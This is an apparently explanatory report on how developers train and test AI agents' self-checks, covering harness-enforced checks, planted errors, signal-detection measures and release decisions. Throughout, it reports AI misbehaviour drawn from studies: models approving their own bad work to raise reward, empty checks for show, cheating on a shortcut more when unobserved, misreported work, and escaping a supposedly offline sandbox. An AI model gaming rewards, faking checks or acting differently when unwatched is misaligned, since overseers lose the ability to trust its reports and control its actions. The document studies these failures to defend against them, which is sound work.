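Suppose 90% of proposed steps are right. A strict check that rejects half of the right steps and accepts 10% of the wrong ones needs 2.2 attempts per accepted step, and 2.2% of accepted steps are wrong. A lenient check that rejects 10% of the right steps and accepts half of the wrong ones needs 1.2 attempts, but 5.8% of accepted steps are wrong. If the model has only enough tokens for a few attempts, it may finish more problems and earn more reward with the lenient check.

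A model that grades its own work during training can raise its score simply by approving bad responses instead of writing better ones. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow instructions and used the same model to judge whether it had. Within 400 training steps, its score on an independent test fell from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the reward it gave itself rose. The researchers call this "always-yes collapse".

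The researchers stabilised the training by adding examples with known labels, examples from the model's recent work, and a penalty for approving parts of responses that had failed overall. With these changes, the score rose to 77.0%. In a separate, longer experiment with an external model as the judge, it reached 84.2%. When the stakes are high, a checker should therefore learn from labels that come from outside the model.

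### Leaving compulsory checks to the harness

Training can't remove a check that the model doesn't control. For example, a payment tool can block any transfer whose account number doesn't match the supplier database. The tool makes the comparison itself, so the model can't skip it or misread the result, even if it has learned to save tokens.

This works well for the few actions that could do serious harm, but someone has to build and maintain the rule, and every payment takes slightly longer. It will also block some legitimate payments, for example to a supplier that has just changed banks, so there must be a way to ask a person. The harness also has to cover every route to the action, because a rule in the payment tool won't stop an agent that can reach the bank through a web browser.

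The developer should use the same harness in training and not count compulsory checks toward the length penalty. Otherwise, training may discourage actions that trigger a check, even when the user needs those actions.

A harness can't determine whether the agent has enough evidence. Sin and colleagues tested one that rejected an agent's first answer and prompted it to check whether its evidence identified the answer. This raised the untrained models' accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points on the household tasks, but changed it by less than 2 points on the other two benchmarks. In the games with cups and similar objects, the agents gathered more evidence after only 2% to 17% of these prompts. Otherwise they usually repeated their answer.

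If a harness requires only a written review before a deletion, a model can write "reviewed, no problems found" without opening a file. It is better to require something that a program can test, such as a backup that restores successfully.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the developer must know | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight or cap errors | The loss from each kind of error, or an acceptable rate | Thousands of graded results for rare errors | The model makes errors that the grader misses |
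| Reward the evidence | The exact probability of each answer | A simulator with known rules | The model keeps looking when it can learn nothing more |
| Penalise and credit steps | Rules that a program can test | Writing the rules and some demonstrations | The model avoids acting, or takes the step and ignores the result |
| Price checks by need | The true outcome of each training task | A working environment in which to run the checks | The model makes an empty check before a doubtful answer |
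| Train checking separately | Which of the model's answers are right | Additional training | The model raises too many alarms, or approves everything if it grades itself |
| Use the harness | Which actions need a check and what counts as passing | Building the rule and a delay at each action | The model meets the requirement in form only |

The harness is usually the best place to start for irreversible actions, because it doesn't depend on successful training. Penalties and credits suit procedures that are too numerous or varied to block one by one. The other methods are more useful for checks that require judgement, such as deciding whether a contract summary is faithful, but they need reliable labels or probabilities, which a company may not have.

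Most companies can't retrain the models they use, but they can use a harness, and they can choose between models by testing how well each one checks its work.

### Checks for show

Any training method that rewards the act of checking may produce useless checks. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research which found that most apparent self-checks in reasoning models were "fake verification", with little effect on the final answer. If an empty check gets the same reward as a real one and uses fewer tokens, training will favour the empty one, even if the model has no intent to deceive.

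Li and Shi gave a model credit for running tests while it tried to repair software. In two training runs, it ended up running about 8 and 13 tests per task, several times as many as a model trained only on outcomes, but it still repaired essentially no bugs. They acknowledge that part of the increase came from the credit itself. Some of the improvement was probably real, because the model also repeated fewer failed commands and left fewer edits untested. It may have been too weak to fix the bugs, but the number of tests isn't enough to tell whether it learned anything from them.

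Sin and colleagues found that models made ineffective checks even though the reward gave no credit for them. When one of their trained models had settled on a cup but not yet answered, it nearly always lifted that cup next. Across the games with cups and similar objects, when the three models had settled on a single answer, they gave it about 79% of the time, whether or not the evidence was sufficient. When the answer was wrong and they took an extra step, they named the same wrong answer afterward in 66% of cases. The check persisted because an extra step carried so little penalty, and it failed because the models often misread what they saw.

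One remedy is to plant errors in the training tasks, so that a model must use the result of a check to succeed. The shipping agent's address lookup reduced its reward by more than it added. If the developer makes one address in 20 wrong, looking up the customer's record and acting on it adds 0.05 to the reward on average, which outweighs the 0.01 penalty for the lookup. An agent that ignores the record gains nothing from the lookup and still loses 0.01. Adding a credit of 0.02 for opening the record would reward the agent even if it ignored what it found.

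The planted errors must resemble real ones. If every altered address has the same postcode, the agent can learn to look for that postcode and ignore the database. The developer should also keep some kinds of error out of training and test the agent on them. Otherwise, an agent that has learned to catch only the planted kinds could seem to check well.

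## Testing whether the checks still protect

Suppose a company updates the model behind its agent. The new version scores the same on the company's tests and uses fewer tokens. It may have dropped only pointless rechecks, or it may also have stopped looking up account numbers before preparing payments.

### Why the average score looks the same

The score can't show which of these has happened, because the errors that protective checks prevent are rare. Suppose the old version gets 2% of tasks wrong, and losing a check raises that to 2.2%. On a 1,000-task test, the old version would make about 20 errors and the new one about 22, but chance alone often moves such a count by four or five. Other changes can also hide the loss. The score may even rise if the new version no longer spoils good work by rechecking it.

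A standard formula gives the number of tasks that each version must attempt before a test can reliably tell two rates, r₁ and r₂, apart:

**n = 7.84 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²**

With the constant 7.84, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no difference. For error rates of 2% and 2.2%, n is about 80,000, far more than most companies could grade.

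### What a test without failures can prove

A company may instead want to show that one serious failure, such as paying the wrong account, is rare. If an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks, the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is 0.999^n, which falls below 5% at 2,995 tasks. So a company that sees no failures in about 3,000 tasks can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, n tasks without a failure rule out rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level. If one failure occurs, the same claim takes about 4,700 tasks. The tasks must also be independent, so 300 rewordings of each of ten tasks don't count as 3,000 tasks.

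Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this rule to AI safety tests. One well-known test has 520 harmful requests, and a model that refuses them all could still fail on up to 0.57% of such requests. A clean result is more useful for judging common failures than rare ones. A model that fails once in 200 requests is about 14 times as likely to pass cleanly as one that fails once in 100, but a model that fails once in 2,000 is only 1.3 times as likely to do so as one that fails once in 1,000. Kaur compared eight sets of tests with this standard and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

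Comparing two versions of a model is harder still. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that 2,000 runs of each version typically produce no failures. Both then have the same upper limit on their failure rate, so nobody can tell whether the additional training made the failure rarer. The paper reverses and exaggerates the training's effect on the model's choice of each token until the failure becomes common, measures the failure rate there, and uses it to estimate the rate in the normal model. This requires access to the model's internals, which most companies don't have.

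### Planting errors

A company without that access can make errors common by planting them. For example, a tester can change the account number on an invoice and see whether the agent notices. If the old version catches 90% of planted errors and the new one catches 80%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200 planted errors per version. The table compares this with waiting for errors to occur naturally.

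| Detection falls from 90% to | Planted errors per version | Ordinary tasks if 1% contain an error | Ordinary tasks if 1 in 500 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 680 | 68,000 | 340,000 |
| 80% | 200 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 70% | 60 | 6,000 | 30,000 |

A planted error is informative only if a model that makes the check would respond differently from one that doesn't. Another customer's address is a good test of the shipping agent's lookup because it looks fine until the agent opens the database, whereas the agent would notice a missing street name without the lookup. In Kaur's example, if a test makes an unsafe model fail 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, one pass is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 passes on ordinary prompts that the unsafe model fails once in 1,000 tries. If both models fail the test 90% of the time, a pass is no evidence of safety.

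The tester also needs matching tasks without errors, because an agent that flagged everything would catch every planted error. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built 637 pairs, each with one run containing a planted fault and one clean run, to test systems that grade agents' work. They scored each system by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. Their own system caught 97% of the faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean runs.

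### Making the errors realistic

The best source of planted errors is a record of the agent's past mistakes. A tester who invents errors will tend to choose ones that are easy to think of, which may also be easy to catch. The planted errors should appear where the agent's own errors appear, because models, including some commercial ones, are less likely to correct mistakes in their own work. Tsui found that Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 41% less often when an error appeared as its own than when it appeared as the user's. A test that put every error in the user's message would make the agent's self-checks look better than they are.

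Even carefully planted errors won't match the mix of real ones, so an agent that catches 90% of planted errors won't necessarily catch 90% of real errors. That rate is more useful for comparing two versions of the agent on the same set of planted errors.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and check more carefully than usual. Its written output may not show that it noticed. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking the model afterwards doesn't reveal whether it had noticed during the task.

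Recognising a test can change what a model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to take an illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The study was a few days' work on one environment, and it measured cheating rather than checking. But an agent that cheats less when it knows it is being tested might also check more.

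Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimated how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

A tester can measure part of this effect by giving the agent the same planted errors with and without a line saying it is being tested. If the agent catches more errors with the line, its test results probably overstate how well it checks in ordinary work. If the line makes no difference, the agent may check equally well either way, or it may have recognised the test both times. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) compares test runs with transcripts of real use to see whether the task or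 the environment gives the test away. The company can make its own test harder to spot by planting errors in copies of real jobs, with the usual tools and history, and keeping those jobs to a small share of the batch.

### Better checks or just more alarms

If a new version catches more planted errors, it may have become better at telling wrong work from right, or it may just raise the alarm more readily. Signal detection theory separates the two. It uses the hit rate (the share of errors that cause an alarm) and the false-alarm rate (the share of right results that cause one):

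**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

**criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]**

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 80% gives 0.84 and 90% gives 1.28, while 20% gives −0.84 and 10% gives −1.28. The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") shows how well alarms track real errors. The criterion shows how much it takes to trigger an alarm, so a lower criterion means more alarms.

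| Version | Errors flagged | Right results flagged | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| B | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| C | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

Version B catches more errors than A only because it raises more alarms. Version C distinguishes correct work from faulty work better than either. A company that tested only on tasks with planted errors would measure the same 90% catch rate for B and C.

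### What the word "wait" reveals

Some people look for checks by counting words such as "wait" in a model's reasoning. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested what "wait" signals by having a model continue partial solutions to maths problems, each in its original form and in a copy with one arithmetic error. They recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences.

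They did this with an open 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, before and after reinforcement learning on maths:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after an error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after a correct step | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion | 0.46 | 0.01 |

After training, "wait" became a better sign of an error, but the model also wrote it more readily. In one solution, it wrote the word 36 times, including "Wait, 2 is 2/1." The word is still weak evidence when errors are rare. If 1% of steps are wrong, about 97% of the steps that the trained model follows with "wait" are correct.

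A "wait" is useful only if the model then corrects the error, and the evidence on that is unclear. According to an automated judge, the share of "waits" soon followed by a revision fell from 51% to 42% during training. But when Kou and colleagues had people label a sample of 60 sentences, the human labels showed revisions rising from 1.3% to 15.9% of sentences, while the judge's labels for the same sample showed them falling from 26.0% to 12.9%. The sample is small, but the disagreement is a good reason to test an automated judge against people before trusting its trends.

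In one experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write "wait" often, then trained it with an outcome reward. The model stopped writing the word, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. So a company can't tell whether a new version checks more or less from how often it writes "wait".

### Grading the work before and after each check

A better measure is how the check changes the work. For each check, the company should save the result just before and just after, grade both by the same standard, and count fixes and breaks separately. Reitich warns that the two grades must measure the same thing. If the first grade records whether a price is right and the second records whether a reviewer approved it, comparing them gives the reviewer's error rates, not the fix and break rates.

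In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The researchers found the point where each agent first had a complete solution, replayed its commands up to that point on a fresh machine, and graded the result with the task's official tests. The agents went on to check 99.5% of these solutions, so all ten would have looked nearly perfect if judged by how often they checked. But they detected only 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired only 49% of the ones they detected, which implies that they fixed about 30% of all wrong solutions. When a check found no problem, the solution was right only 52% of the time. The agents differed most in how often they repaired the errors they detected, from 24% to 76%.

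The company should also weight each remaining error by the loss it causes, and investigate why the checks missed the serious ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of failed runs contained earlier evidence that contradicted the error, and that in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The study classified 44 runs as "incorrect verification", but the underlying errors had five kinds of origin, including wrong decisions, invented facts and misread results, so recording only that "the check failed" isn't enough to identify what to repair.

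### Confirming that claimed checks took place

The company should also look in the tool records for each check the agent claims to have made. In an example from Sanayei and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to track February's spending and update a savings report, and the assistant replies that it has done so. The saved report gives $1,147 for Amazon purchases, but the account data the assistant retrieved shows $1,832.48. The records also show whether the assistant opened the account before or after it wrote the total, which the finished report does not show.

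Sanayei and colleagues' grading system accepts a claim only after a separate step compares it with the original record. On 100 long tasks, it scored 0.96 on a measure that combines how many failures a grader finds with how many of its alarms are right. A grader that read only the agent's reply scored 0.65. The system cost about $3 per task, which is reasonable for an audit but too much for every routine reply.

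Models sometimes run checks for show, so a record that the agent opened the right page doesn't prove that it used what it found there. The planted errors test whether it did.

### Removing one check at a time

To find out what a check contributes, the company can switch it off in a copy of the system and run the planted errors again. It should change only one thing at a time, and the copy should be unable to make real payments or send real messages. Someone must test that isolation first, because in the cybersecurity tests described earlier, Claude models reached real systems from an environment that was supposed to be offline. Looking for damage afterwards is a poor substitute, because Anthropic's first search for such cases covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained a fourth incident.

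When two checks protect the same action, each can seem almost unnecessary when tested alone, because the other still catches most of the errors. Suppose an agent looks up each account number and also compares it with the one on the supplier's last invoice. With both checks, the agent catches 198 of 200 planted errors. It catches 190 without the lookup, 188 without the comparison, and only 20 with neither. The company should therefore also test removing such checks together before it concludes that it can do without either.

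### Deciding in advance what blocks a release

Once a new version is ready and cheaper to run, people will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The company should therefore write down beforehand which results will block the release. For example, it might block any version that is worse at catching errors before irreversible actions, reports checks that don't match the records, or has a higher expected loss.

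The company should also limit retesting. With 200 planted errors, a version whose detection rate has fallen from 90% to 80% still has about a one in five chance of passing. If the company tests it three times and accepts any pass, that chance rises to nearly half.

### Two versions with the same accuracy

In this invented example, an agent handles 10,000 tasks a month: 9,500 routine replies and 500 payments to suppliers. A wrong reply costs the company $5, and a wrong payment costs $2,000. The agent drafts 50 of the payments with the wrong account number, then checks all 500. A clerk confirms each alarm before changing anything, so false alarms do no damage. The table shows monthly averages for the current version of the check and a shorter one, with tokens at $40 per million.

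| | Current version | Shorter version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies | 195 | 190 |
| Wrong payments | 5 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% |
| Cost of tokens | $800 | $600 |
| Loss from errors | $10,975 | $20,950 |
| Total | $11,775 | $21,550 |

The shorter version makes five fewer mistakes in replies, because it no longer rewrites good replies, and five more in payments. Its overall accuracy is the same and its tokens cost $200 less, but it costs the company almost $10,000 more a month. The company couldn't learn this from a month's trial, because a difference between 5 and 10 wrong payments could easily be chance.

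The company prepares 2,000 test payments, 200 of them with wrong account numbers copied from past mistakes. The current version of the check catches 180 of the 200, and the shorter version catches 160. Both raise false alarms on 36 of the 1,800 correct payments, or 2%, so the shorter version is worse at telling wrong payments from correct ones, with a d′ of 2.9 instead of 3.3. If its false alarm rate had also fallen, to about 0.6%, d′ would be unchanged, and the company could have tried to make it raise alarms more readily.

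The measured fall is 10 percentage points, and allowing for chance, the true fall is probably between 3 and 17. For each point, an extra half a wrong payment gets through each month on average, which costs $1,000. Even a 3-point fall would cost $3,000 a month, while the shorter version saves only $225 on tokens and replies. The company had decided to block any version with a higher expected loss, so it blocks this one.

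Even if both versions had caught 180 errors, the shorter one could still have been up to 6 points worse, which would cost $6,000 a month. The company doesn't want to depend on such a test for every new version, so it has the harness compare each account number with the supplier database before any payment goes out. When the company runs the planted errors again, only 2 of the 200 get through with either version. The shorter version would now cost about $2,550 a month, including tokens, and the company releases it.
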